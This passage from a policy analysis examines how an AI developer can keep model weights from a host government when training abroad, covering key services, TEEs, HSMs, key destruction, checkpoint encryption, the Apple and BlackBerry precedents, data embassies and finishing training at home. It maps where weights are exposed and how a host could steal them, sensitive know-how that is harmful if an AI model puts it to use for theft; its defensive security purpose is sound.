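Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key service. The easiest is the cloud company's own service, which may already be able to check attestation reports. But the cloud company can physically reach that service, and a thief who took over the developer's account could give themselves access with one change to the rules. The developer can instead run a key service on its own machine elsewhere, but must then build the service securely, check the reports correctly and protect a connection over an outside network. The third place is inside the TEE, so that the master key never leaves the protected hardware.

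Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND as effectively requiring the master key to be inside the TEE from SL4 upward. That makes sense as a defense against a corrupt administrator, because no human ever has the key. It is a worse idea in a foreign data center, where the host can take the hardware apart. RAND's requirement assumes a TEE that withstands physical attacks, which chipmakers don't promise for current chips. Keeping the master key in an HSM in the United States seems better in that case, since the host would have to obtain each data key through a request that the developer can log and refuse.

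The developer can also keep the key service offline and connect it only when a server needs to load the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest this for particularly risky models. A stolen account or forged report would then work only during those short periods, when somebody is likely to be watching.

### A server with no connection

A disconnected server can't reach a key service in another country, so either the key service is also on site or a person brings the key.

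Google Cloud's *Encryption at rest* describes two layers of encryption in Google's air-gapped system. The drives encrypt themselves, and a second layer uses a different key for each storage volume. HSMs outside the drives, located in the customer's own deployment, hold both sets of keys. This arrangement protects the customer's data but doesn't establish where Google keeps the key to Gemini's weights. If the system can restart without help, that key or something that unlocks it must also be on site. Other companies sell equipment for this situation, including Fortanix, which markets CPU and GPU attestation for disconnected defense sites.

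A local key service can follow the same six steps, but the host then has the encrypted weights, the HSM and the server entitled to request the key. Getting a request past the HSM's checks would probably be an easier way to steal the model than breaking the device open, because it will unwrap a data key for any request that passes. The developer can't see those requests until someone visits the site and reads the log. If Intel revokes a stolen signing key, the local service won't have the revocation until someone brings an update.

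A trusted employee could avoid some of this by bringing the key, starting the server and taking the key away again, leaving it on site only in the server's memory. This is inconvenient but possible for one server that restarts a few times a year.

葉 (2026) reports in *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* that Google will bring Gemini to Google Cloud Dedicated, which local partner companies mostly run for customers in Europe and elsewhere. The partner can run the system for 12 months without any connection to Google and can block Google's updates. Google hasn't given a launch date for Gemini there.

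European customers want a system that can run for a year without Google because it protects them if Washington or Google cuts them off. But it also removes a safeguard for the weights. The connected server stops after half an hour without Google, whereas the disconnected system needs everything that unlocks the model to be on site for the whole year. If Gemini works under the same terms, a host government that took over the local partner would have 12 months to attack the hardware while the model was still running.

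### Destroying the keys

Destroying the master key makes every file whose data key it protects unreadable, provided no other copy of either key survives. There are 2^256 possible data keys, far too many to try. One command to an HSM in the United States could therefore make thousands of checkpoints in Abu Dhabi unreadable within seconds, including forgotten ones and those on broken drives that a technician took away.

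Being able to make stored weights unreadable by destroying the master key is the best argument for encrypting everything stored at a foreign site, but it only works if the host has no way around that key. A host that has copied the unencrypted weights from memory doesn't need any key. A host that copied a data key while a server was using it can still open the files encrypted with that key after the developer destroys the master key. A backup of the master key would also let the host decrypt the files, so the developer has to know how many backups exist and where they are.

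Destroying the master key doesn't remove the weights from GPU memory, so the developer also has to shut down any machines that are still running. Those machines need a timer like Google's to shut them down if the host cuts the connection before the developer can.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic raise another problem, known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The host keeps the encrypted weights until it can decrypt them, perhaps with a quantum computer. Cryptographers mostly expect 256-bit data keys to survive quantum computers, but the temporary public key used in key release may be vulnerable if it relies on an older algorithm. A host that had recorded the exchange could then recover the data key years after the developer had destroyed its own copy. Newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers should prevent this, and a model that old might not be worth much.

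A developer also has to be willing to order the key destroyed. If the only copy of the latest checkpoint is in the foreign data center, destroying its key throws away weeks of training, possibly because of a false alarm. A recent copy at home, under a separate master key, would make that decision much easier.

### One checkpoint, from GPU memory to disk

Jain and colleagues consider training less exposed than inference because the weights keep changing during training and stay in a few tightly managed clusters, whereas a finished model sits unchanged on many rented machines for months. That is reasonable for a company that trains in its own buildings, but less reassuring when the host state has power over the building. A thief doesn't need the final weights, since any checkpoint from the last days of the run would be nearly as good.

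When the 14-terabyte checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model is split across 1,000 GPUs, each GPU holds about 14 gigabytes of it in readable form before the save begins. Each GPU first copies its share to the CPU's memory. Without confidential mode, the data crosses the PCIe connection unencrypted. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier attack, Hermes, that reconstructed a neural network exactly from PCIe traffic alone. In confidential mode, the GPU encrypts the data before sending it, and the CPU decrypts it inside the TEE.

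The training program then encrypts the checkpoint with a data key. During encryption, the CPU's memory contains both the readable checkpoint and the key. Many training programs save in the background while the GPUs resume training, so a readable copy may remain in memory until the save finishes. After that, only encrypted data should travel to the drive, shared storage and any backup.

| Stage | Readable weights? | Which keys are there? |
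|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Yes, throughout the run | Session keys in confidential mode |
| PCIe connection | Yes, unless confidential mode is on | None |
| CPU memory during the save | Yes, inside the TEE in confidential mode | Data key |
| Drive in the server | No | Wrapped data key |
| Shared storage and backups | No | Wrapped data key |
| CPU and GPU memory after a restart | Yes | Data key, until the program erases it |

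The table covers the case where the program encrypts the checkpoint before it leaves the server's memory. If the developer relies only on self-encrypting drives, the data stays readable until it reaches the drive. If the shared storage system does the encrypting, readable data also crosses the storage network. Both arrangements protect the data on a stolen drive, but they give the host more connections on which to intercept readable data.

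Jain and colleagues propose shuffling the layout of the weights in GPU memory so that a raw copy makes no sense without a map. They tested this on inference and left training to future work. The method is meant to make theft harder, but it doesn't protect against someone who controls the server's operating system, where the map is kept.

### Keys for a run that keeps restarting

An inference server may need its data key only once every few weeks, while a training run handles keys all day. At MLCommons's rates, a cluster of about 16,000 chips saves a checkpoint roughly every nine minutes, and one of 100,000 chips saves one about every 90 seconds, or 967 a day. If each checkpoint is 14 terabytes, the larger cluster encrypts 13.5 petabytes a day. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that even the finished weights of a large model can exceed the amount of data that a single key can safely encrypt.

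The developer can avoid this by using a fresh data key for every checkpoint. This also makes old checkpoints easy to dispose of, because destroying a checkpoint's data key makes every copy of that checkpoint useless and leaves newer checkpoints intact.

The site can save encrypted checkpoints without holding a master key. The developer can give the training machines a public key and keep the matching private key in an HSM in the United States. For each checkpoint, the machines create a data key, encrypt the file with it, wrap the data key with the public key and erase the unwrapped copy. They can then keep saving checkpoints even if the connection to the United States fails, but they can't decrypt earlier ones.

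Restarts are the main difficulty. A cluster of 100,000 chips that failed at the same rate per chip as Meta's Llama 3 run would need almost 50 restarts a day. Each restart needs a data key from the HSM unless surviving machines can supply the missing data from memory. Keeping the key service offline until someone needs it would work badly, because someone would need it about every half hour. Staff who approve 50 requests a day will soon stop checking them closely and could easily miss a false one.

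The developer could keep the latest data key in memory at the site, so that restarts didn't have to wait for a key from the United States. Restarts would be much faster, and the cluster would keep working through a network failure, but the host could always find a current key in the building. This matters less on a run without confidential mode, because a host that can read the key from a server's memory can probably read the weights from it too.

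### Engineers and backups

Researchers also need to test checkpoints to see whether the model is improving, and engineers need to open them to find out why a run has gone wrong. If they do this on other machines at the site, each of those machines needs the data key and then has a readable copy of the weights. Approving their tools to receive the key is as hard as approving training code, because researchers change both constantly.

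Pattern Labs and Anthropic briefly suggest two ways to protect weights before a model is finished. The developer can do all the training inside a TEE, which isn't yet practical for a large cluster. Or it can secure the training machines as well as possible, encrypt the finished model and immediately destroy every unencrypted copy. They call the second method "best-effort", which seems accurate against a host government, since the government has the whole training run to copy the weights before the developer destroys anything.

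A developer can at least test checkpoints in the United States. A connection of 100 gigabits per second can carry the weights there within minutes, and researchers can then examine them without anyone at the foreign site having permission to decrypt them. Local staff could then replace broken drives and servers without handling a key.

The developer can also send some backups abroad over the same connection, which could carry at most 77 full checkpoints a day, or about one in thirteen of those that the larger cluster produces. Sending even one every few hours would limit the loss if the developer had to destroy the keys. The rest would stay in the host country, and each would give the host another encrypted copy to collect. The developer should erase the data keys for these backups as soon as newer checkpoints replace them, including any copies of the keys in the key service's own backups.

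## Apple in China and BlackBerry in the Gulf

If a developer keeps its master key in the United States and refuses to release it, the host government can refuse to let the data center operate on those terms. China had a similar dispute with Apple over the keys to Apple customers' data, as did the UAE and Saudi Arabia with BlackBerry's maker over encrypted messages. Neither dispute involved AI, but in both, the government got at least part of what it wanted by threatening the company's business instead of breaking its encryption.

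### Apple's keys move to China

In November 2016, China approved a law requiring companies to keep personal information and "important data" collected in China inside the country. Apple's main problem was iCloud, which stores its customers' photos, emails, contacts and documents. Apple encrypts this data but holds the keys to most of it, and whoever controls those keys can read the data they protect.

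Much of what is publicly known about the talks comes from a May 2021 New York Times investigation by Jack Nicas, Raymond Zhong and Daisuke Wakabayashi, who reviewed internal Apple documents and interviewed 17 current and former employees and four security experts. According to the Business Standard reprint, *Censorship, surveillance and profits*, Apple wanted to keep the keys in the United States and Chinese officials wanted them in China. The first agreement deliberately left the location vague. The law took effect in June 2017, and eight months later the keys were on their way to China. It is unclear what led to the change.

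On February 28, 2018, Apple began transferring the iCloud data of users who had set China as their country to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), a company owned by the government of Guizhou province. Apple admitted that new regulations had forced the move. Shortly before the transfer, in Cryptography Engineering's *Apple in China* (2018), the cryptographer Matthew Green asked how secure the data would be wherever Apple stored it. The answer depended on who held the keys.

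US law has long prohibited American companies from giving data to Chinese law enforcement. According to the longer reprint of the investigation in the Bangkok Post, Apple dealt with this by giving GCBD legal ownership of the data and rewriting its terms of service to make GCBD the provider and Apple "an additional party". The Chinese authorities now send their requests to GCBD, and Apple believes this shields it from American law. Amnesty International points out that GCBD has to comply with requests in criminal investigations and has few, if any, legal ways to refuse.

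China also had a say in the hardware. Apple usually stores iCloud keys in HSMs made by the French company Thales. Two employees told the reporters that China would not approve these devices, so Apple built new ones for its Chinese sites, according to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Is in a Uniquely Delicate Position*. In *A Hard Bargain for Apple in China* (2021), a collection of reactions to the investigation, Green suggested that China may have considered the Western devices either not secure enough or too secure. Either way, a host government that has to approve security equipment can block the device that a developer's whole key system depends on.

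### Has the Chinese government read the data?

There is no public proof that the Chinese government has accessed the data. The documents the reporters reviewed show only that Apple made compromises that would make access easier. Chinese state employees physically manage the computers, and the keys are in the same data centers as the data. Security experts and Apple engineers told the reporters that it was now nearly impossible for Apple to stop the government from accessing the emails, photos and locations of millions of people.

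Apple replied that it still controlled the keys and had never compromised the security of its users' data. It also said its encryption in China was more advanced than what it used elsewhere.

Both accounts could be true. Apple may control the software that uses the keys, which would stop a curious GCBD employee from looking up someone's photos, but the experts were considering a government that can work on the machines for as long as it likes. But the government may not need to attack anything. Apple's Chinese terms of service give both companies "access to all data that you store on this service" and let them share it under applicable law. Amnesty International notes that a lot depends on when Apple would let GCBD and the authorities have decrypted data.

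Apple had shown it would fight a government over encryption when it refused to help the FBI break into the iPhone of a terrorist in San Bernardino, California. But the Chinese government, unlike the FBI, could close Apple's factories. By 2021 Apple assembled nearly all its products in China and earned a fifth of its revenue in the region, about $55 billion a year. Doug Guthrie, a business school dean whom Apple hired in 2014 to help it deal with China, concluded that no other country could offer what Apple's supply chain required, and said that relying on it meant being "married to China."

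The technology writer John Gruber thought Apple's only alternative was to refuse, in which case China would have shut down iCloud and probably banned Apple's devices. Mike Rockwell, another writer, replied that Apple could have let customers store their data at home and encrypt it between their own devices. Apple would then have had nothing to hand over. This would work for photos, which a server only has to store, but not for weights, which the server has to compute with.

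### The BlackBerry dispute

In 2010 Research In Motion (RIM), the Canadian maker of the BlackBerry phone, processed encrypted customer messages at centers outside the UAE, mainly in Canada. The UAE worried that its courts couldn't make RIM hand over data from those servers, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Some Blackberry Services In UAE and Saudi Arabia To Be Cut*. Traffic from other smartphones was easier to monitor.

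The Emirati telecoms regulator had been trying since 2007 to make BlackBerry comply with its rules. In August 2010 it announced that it would suspend BlackBerry's messaging, email and web browsing on October 11. The ban would have affected about 500,000 local users, as well as visitors to the region's main business hub, according to Associated Press' *UAE, BlackBerry resolve dispute, averting ban* (2010). To avoid it, BlackBerry's maker, RIM, had to find a way to put its encrypted servers in the country so that the government could access emails and other data. The Express Tribune (2010) reported that the UAE said the United States and Russia already had such access.

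Three days before the deadline, the regulator said that BlackBerry now complied with its rules. In its statement, carried in Emirates News Agency's *All Blackberry services in the UAE to continue to operate as normal* (2010), the regulator thanked RIM for its "positive engagement and collaboration" but gave no terms. It did say that a solution had been "applied", according to CRN's *UAE Says RIM Played Ball, Will Maintain BlackBerry Service*. Index on Censorship (2010) noted that RIM refused to say what it had done.

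Saudi Arabia made a similar threat but let BlackBerry's messenger keep running in August 2010, after the Saudi regulator reported progress on its requirements. India also threatened a ban. Breaking Travel News' *UAE withdraws BlackBerry ban threat* (2010) says RIM had to make concessions to keep its markets.

The public record doesn't show whether RIM installed servers in the UAE, gave the government a way to read some messages or offered something smaller. I have little basis for guessing, but it seems unlikely that the regulator would ask for access for three years, announce a ban and then accept nothing. But it may not have wanted to cut off half a million customers, and a secret agreement let both sides claim success.

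The secrecy is a problem in itself, because if an AI developer quietly agreed to keep a key in Abu Dhabi, its customers and the US government might never find out. Chip licenses used to come with reporting requirements, but the largest American companies no longer need licenses to send chips to the UAE.

### Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg

A host government can also promise in advance not to demand access. A data embassy is a data center, or part of one, that holds one country's data on another's territory under the first country's legal control. Estonia set up the first one. It decided to store critical data abroad after cyberattacks in 2007 knocked out its banks, newspapers and government websites (Nighat 2026, *Data embassies*).

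Estonia signed a treaty with Luxembourg on June 20, 2017. Luxembourg provides the space, and Estonia owns the equipment. Patrick Houtsch, who ran the Luxembourg government's IT center, told Euronews (2019) that immunity was the innovative part, since a commercial cloud company couldn't have given Estonia the same guarantees. The text, in Chambre des Députés' *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (2017), offers different amounts of protection against the four ways a host could take data:

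| Route | What the treaty provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal order | No search or seizure of the premises or data; immunity for the equipment | Either side can end the treaty with 24 months' notice |
| Covert theft | No official may enter without Estonia's approval; Estonia may encrypt its communications as it likes | Luxembourg may presume approval in a fire or similar emergency |
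| Pressure on people | Nothing specific | Staff have no immunity |
| Force | Luxembourg must protect the site as well as it protects its own | Luxembourg's own forces provide the protection |

The emergency exception is sensible because firefighters shouldn't have to wait for Estonia's permission to enter. But a less friendly host could use a false alarm to get a few minutes of unsupervised access to a server. Estonia has little reason to fear this from Luxembourg, a fellow member of the European Union and NATO.

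Despite its name, the site isn't legally an embassy. Luxembourg's government told its parliament that the Vienna Convention on diplomatic relations doesn't apply, although Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg borrows heavily from it. Estonia's protection therefore depends on the terms of that treaty alone.

### Saudi and Emirati versions

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025, would create three kinds of hub. A private hub would serve only a foreign government. An extended hub would let a foreign operator host data under the law of the operator's home country. In a virtual hub, a provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia would host customers' data under the law of the customers' country.

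An extended hub seems the closest fit for an American AI developer. The US government would have to sign an agreement with Saudi Arabia and guarantee that the operator followed the relevant laws. Even then, it is unclear whether the operator would have immunity. According to CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025), the draft clearly provides diplomatic-style privileges for private hubs but only suggests them for extended ones.

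The Saudi Council of Ministers could cancel any of these arrangements to protect the kingdom's safety, national security or sovereignty. According to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*, the law's provisions would then continue to apply for at least 120 days so that customers could move out. That would be ample time to transfer the weights home, which takes minutes over a fast link, but not to relocate a data center's chips.

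A more serious weakness is the provision that nothing in the law may prejudice Saudi safety, national security or sovereignty. A government that badly wanted a frontier model would probably call it a matter of national security, and might then argue that the promised immunity did not apply. The law may not pass in any form. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a later overview, says the kingdom has not enacted it.

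In the UAE, G42 announced its own "Digital Embassies" in January 2026, along with Greenshield, a system for governments that want to run AI on infrastructure abroad under their own laws. According to The National (2026), agreements between governments would settle jurisdiction and sovereign rights in advance, and G42's partnership with Microsoft supports the plan. According to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026), G42 is pitching the plan as protection from disasters and cybercrime, and as cheaper for countries where land and energy are expensive.

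The UAE has made data embassy agreements with France and Italy, Computer Weekly reports. Its January 2026 agreement with India was only to explore the idea, according to the *List of outcomes* from the Indian Prime Minister's Office. The United States and the UAE have signed agreements on AI, including one in September 2024, but neither government appears to have published a promise that Emirati officials will stay out of American data centers in the UAE. The assurance agreement between Microsoft and G42 is a contract between companies, so it can't limit the powers of the Emirati police.

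A treaty for weights would also have to cover company property, since frontier models belong to companies. Estonia's treaty covers data that belongs to the Estonian state and treats it as a state archive. Washington would have to extend its own protection to a company's model and accept a diplomatic dispute if the host broke the agreement.

### What would enforce the promise?

If Estonia and Luxembourg can't settle a dispute by negotiation, three arbitrators decide it. Each country appoints one, and those two choose the third. Their decision is binding, but they have no police to enforce it, and a ruling can't erase a copy that a government has made in secret.

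The host's reputation is probably a stronger restraint. Luxembourg's government told parliament that it wanted the country to become a center of digital trust, and searching Estonia's servers would ruin that plan. G42's embassy business gives the UAE a similar reason to leave foreign servers alone. France and Italy would reconsider their agreements if Emirati officials raided an American site. But like the threat of losing American chips, the risk to a host's reputation does little to prevent secret copying.

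Nighat argues that a data embassy is only as strong as its treaty, the host's stability and the goodwill of the companies that run it. Even a host that honors the treaty may be unable to protect the building. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) cites Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers and concludes that a negotiated agreement can't guarantee physical safety.

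A treaty would still help, mainly against legal orders. Under one, a secret order to the landlord would breach the host's commitments, and a guard could lawfully turn officials away. The treaty should also let the developer choose its encryption devices and keep the keys abroad. Estonia secured a broad right to encrypt its official communications, while Apple couldn't use its usual key-storage devices in China.

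### Emirati encryption and American court orders

The UAE now relies on encryption to keep its own data from foreign courts. It uses the Core42 cloud, which G42 described to the CSIS visitors and which is meant to keep data unreadable to anyone who obtains it under the US CLOUD Act or two Chinese data laws. One G42 representative said the company could therefore technically comply with foreign law and still protect the data.

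Some of this data is very sensitive. M42, G42's healthcare company, had collected about 700,000 DNA samples for a national genome project. Emirati law generally requires health data to stay in the country, but storing it there wouldn't by itself protect it from a US court order to Microsoft.

In 2010 the UAE objected to BlackBerry's encryption because it put messages beyond the reach of Emirati courts, but it now buys encryption that keeps Emirati data from American courts. Both positions make sense for a government that wants to read other people's data and keep its own private, and they leave little doubt that Emirati officials understand why the location of a key matters. American negotiators can argue that if the UAE can run its most sensitive data on a US company's service without letting Washington read it, a US developer can reasonably ask for the same protection from the UAE when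 it runs its model in Abu Dhabi.

### How far the comparison with weights goes

Some of the pressure put on Apple and RIM would also work on an AI developer. A host government can refuse permits unless encryption keys are kept in the country, reject foreign hardware security modules, or require a local company to run the site. It can also give respectable reasons for these demands. A government that depends on an American model may want the keys nearby in case the US government cuts off access, just as European customers want a cloud that can run for a year without Google.

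The host would have a weaker legal claim to the weights, though. China and the UAE could present their demands as ordinary law enforcement, because they wanted data about people who lived or did business in their countries. Weights contain the developer's work and are rarely evidence against a local suspect. A demand for a full copy would look much more like confiscation, although a regulator might present a request for access to the model as safety testing.

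A developer also has more to lose from a single concession. A government that wants a model needs to copy the weights only once, and moving the keys back to the United States afterward would protect only later versions. Monitoring messages requires continued access because people send new ones every day, so a company that regrets cooperating can stop and protect future messages. Apple could also hand over customers' data and still have its own technology to sell, whereas the weights are a large part of what an AI developer sells, which gives the developer a stronger reason to resist than Apple had.

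A developer can also leave more easily than Apple could. Apple couldn't delete its Chinese customers' photos to keep them from the government, but a developer with a copy of its weights at home can erase the ones abroad and lose little except the use of the site. It would probably have time to do so if the host used legal pressure, since RIM had three years of talks and then about two months' notice. Apple's arrangement with GCBD also suggests that a developer shouldn't rely on US law as an excuse to refuse. Apple had a law it could have cited but found a way around it, and the US government has since removed its only export control specifically for weights.

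Leaving would still be expensive. RIM settled when only half a million users were at stake, though it faced similar demands in other countries. Brookings warns that host states could gain leverage over the United States as more of its AI industry comes to depend on foreign sites that would be expensive to relocate. OpenAI is also tied to the UAE through investment. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company headed by Sheikh Tahnoun, was one of the first four equity investors in OpenAI's Stargate project in the United States. OpenAI could move its weights out of Abu Dhabi in a few minutes, but it would still have to deal with Sheikh Tahnoun as an investor in the United States.

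## Finishing the training at home

The host government can't copy weights that have never been in its country. A developer could therefore do most of the training in Abu Dhabi and finish the model in the United States. The host might still copy everything at the site, but it would get an unfinished model. How much this helps depends on how much worse the unfinished model is and how easily the host could finish it.

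A developer could divide the work in at least four ways. The sizes below are for a model with a trillion parameters:

| Design | Weights in the host country | Traffic across the border |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the foreign run early | Every checkpoint up to the stop | One checkpoint out, 2 to 14 TB |
| Pretrain abroad, post-train at home | The complete base model | One checkpoint out, 2 to 14 TB |
| Keep some layers at home | All the other layers | Activations out and gradients back, throughout the run |
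| Generate reinforcement-learning data abroad | A full and nearly current copy | New weights in after every step, finished attempts out |

Activations are the intermediate results that each layer of the model passes to the next.

No developer appears to have said publicly that it split a training run to keep weights from a host government. But some companies have split runs between countries for other reasons, and others have published both unfinished and finished versions of their models. Their results give a fair idea of what each design would protect.

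### Stopping the foreign run early

Developers track pretraining by the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. The loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, so the last part of a run lowers it very little.

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula for the loss. It became known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model they trained with 70 billion parameters. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too soon. The four researchers, from the research group Epoch AI, estimated new constants:

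L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ D^0.3658

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first number is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it sees more text. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the result is

L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739.

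Stopping early changes only the last term. If the run stops after a fraction s of the tokens, that term becomes 0.0752 × s^(−0.3658):

| Share of the run completed | Predicted loss | Increase over the full run |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.9739 | – |
| 90% | 1.9768 | 0.003 |
| 80% | 1.9803 | 0.006 |
| 50% | 1.9956 | 0.022 |

An increase of 0.003 in loss means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability 0.3% lower than the finished model would. Stopping halfway lowers that probability by about 2%. By the same formula, a smaller model planned for about half the compute, with 50 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, would finish with a loss 0.020 higher than the full run's. A host that copied the halfway checkpoint would therefore have a model roughly as good as one the developer could train with half the compute.

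These figures are uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants give increases of 0.004 and 0.031 instead of 0.003 and 0.022. Most of the models used to fit the formula also had far fewer than 70 billion parameters. But under either set of constants, withholding the last tenth of the run barely raises the predicted loss.

Withholding more of the run would delay the developer considerably. If the whole run takes 90 days abroad, the last tenth would take nine days on a home cluster of the same size, or 36 days on one a quarter as large. Half the run would take 180 days on the smaller cluster. The developer presumably went abroad because it didn't have enough chips at home.

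### Why an early checkpoint is worse than the formula predicts

The formula predicts the loss at the end of a run of a given length. The loss at the same point in a longer run differs because of the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Large steps make fast progress but keep the weights bouncing around a good solution, so developers lower the rate near the end to let the weights settle.

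Many runs lower the learning rate along a cosine curve whose shape depends on the planned length. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) explains that the planned endpoint affects every step, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run isn't equivalent to a finished shorter run. If the rate falls to zero along such a curve, it is at half its peak halfway through the run, but only about 2% of its peak after 90%. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide at 90% but overrates the copy at 50%.

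Another common schedule keeps the rate constant for most of the run and then lowers it in a cooldown. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) gives 20% of the run as the usual length, so a checkpoint taken at 80% would have had no cooldown. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) finds that the loss falls much faster as soon as the cooldown begins, so the checkpoint's loss would be noticeably higher than the formula predicts.

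The developer can therefore leave a worse copy abroad, at little extra cost, by running the constant-learning-rate part of training there and sending the checkpoint home for the cooldown.

A host that has a checkpoint from the constant-rate phase can do its own cooldown. *Same Loss, Same Noise, Opposite Schedules* (2026) notes that this kind of schedule lets training resume from any such checkpoint. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the last 20% of training takes about 1.2 × 10^23 operations. Epoch AI puts the top speed of Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, at 989 trillion operations per second, and assumes that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's top speed. At 35%, a thousand H800s would finish the cooldown in about four days.

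A frontier model would take much longer. A 20% cooldown for a run of 10^26 operations would occupy 10,000 of the same chips for a little over two months. The host could shorten the cooldown and accept a somewhat worse model.

### How much the last data adds

The Chinchilla formula also assumes that the data stays the same, but developers often save their best data for the end. The Allen Institute for AI did this with Olmo 3, a family of open models, and published scores from each stage. Arcee AI, a US company, released two checkpoints from the pretraining of its 398-billion-parameter Trinity Large. *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* gives scores after 10 trillion tokens, before the learning rate fell, and *Trinity-Large-Base* gives scores after all 17 trillion.

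| Subject | Olmo 3 32B, before and after its final data | Trinity Large, at 10 and 17 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 48.4 → 69.7 | 48.2 → 65.2 |
| Programming | 29.8 → 39.7 | 81.0 → 88.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.7 → 76.9 | 78.5 → 82.6 |

The mathematics and programming tests differed between the two models, so only the changes within each column are comparable. Each early checkpoint already had most of the final model's general knowledge but was much worse at mathematics. Trinity's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the knowledge test, rose from 51.6 to 66.0.

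The Olmo result is more striking because it took so little training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model first trained on 5.5 trillion tokens. The team stopped there, at 93% of the planned 5.93 trillion, when the learning rate was close to its planned minimum. They then trained two copies on 100 billion tokens each of text rich in mathematics, code and worked answers, a stage known as midtraining, and averaged the two sets of weights. This took about a day and a half on 1,024 H100s, compared with about 45 days for the main run.

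Trinity's later checkpoint was trained on 7 trillion more tokens, with different data and a lower learning rate, so its gains have several possible causes. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* describes three data phases of 10, 4 and 3 trillion tokens, with the early checkpoint taken at the end of the first. Olmo's learning rate also fell during midtraining, so neither release shows how much of the improvement came from the data alone.

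It makes sense for a developer to keep both the cooldown and the final data at home. A small home cluster could handle both, and the foreign site would never receive the best data. But a step that takes the developer little compute is usually easy for the host to imitate, unless it depends on something the host doesn't have. The Allen Institute published its whole 100-billion-token mix, so the host could download it and use it to train the stolen checkpoint. The developer's private data is probably better, and it is the part of this design that the host would find hardest to replace.

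### Pretraining abroad and post-training at home

A developer could also finish the base model abroad and do all the post-training in the United States. That post-training would add the abilities customers notice most, such as following instructions, working through hard problems and using tools.

The finished 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model scored 43.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 95.6% after the first stage of post-training, which used examples of long worked answers. The test conditions differed, and the second test gave the model far more room to reason, but a host that ran the base model without further training would still have a much less useful system.

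The later stages added less:

| Test | After worked examples | After preference training | After initial reinforcement learning | After 21 more days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |

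In preference training, the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The 21 extra days came after the team's first release. Ettinger and colleagues say the model was still improving when they ran out of compute.

A host government could reproduce much of the training done at home. The first stage took Olmo's team about two days, including tests, and used roughly 2.25 million examples that anyone can download. Many of the worked answers came from QwQ-32B, an open Chinese model. A government with a frontier base model, a few hundred GPUs and some competent engineers could probably turn the model into a decent assistant within weeks.

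The host might also buy access to the developer's finished American model and train the stolen base model on its output. DeepSeek used this technique, called distillation, when it post-trained DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, partly on reasoning from its R1 series. The developer might notice the unusual number of requests, however.

### From DeepSeek's $294,000 to today's budgets

DeepSeek's figures suggested that post-training needed very little compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 2.788 million GPU-hours of training on H800 chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million of these, training the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took only 5,000, or about 0.2% of the total.

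DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn the V3 base model into R1, which reasons at length before answering. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an experimental version called R1-Zero took 512 GPUs about 198 hours, and R1 itself took the same GPUs about 80 hours. Another 5,000 GPU-hours went into preparing examples:

512 × (198 + 80) + 5,000 ≈ 147,000 GPU-hours

At $2 per hour, that comes to the widely reported $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* says this was in addition to about $6 million for the base model. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* says public discussion often confused the two stages. The $294,000 covers only R1's training, and a team without DeepSeek's methods would also have to pay for experiments and failed runs.

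If R1 were still typical, post-training at home would be easy for the developer but offer little protection. A host that stole the base model could train it to reason for about 5% of the base model's original training cost.

Budgets for reinforcement learning have grown a lot since then. The 21 extra days on Olmo 3 used 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours, roughly 11% of what the base model took. In May 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor released Composer 2.5. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the model started from an open checkpoint of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reports that 85% of the total compute went into Cursor's own training. Some of this may have been further pretraining on code, but Cursor apparently used more than five times as much compute as Kimi's developer did.

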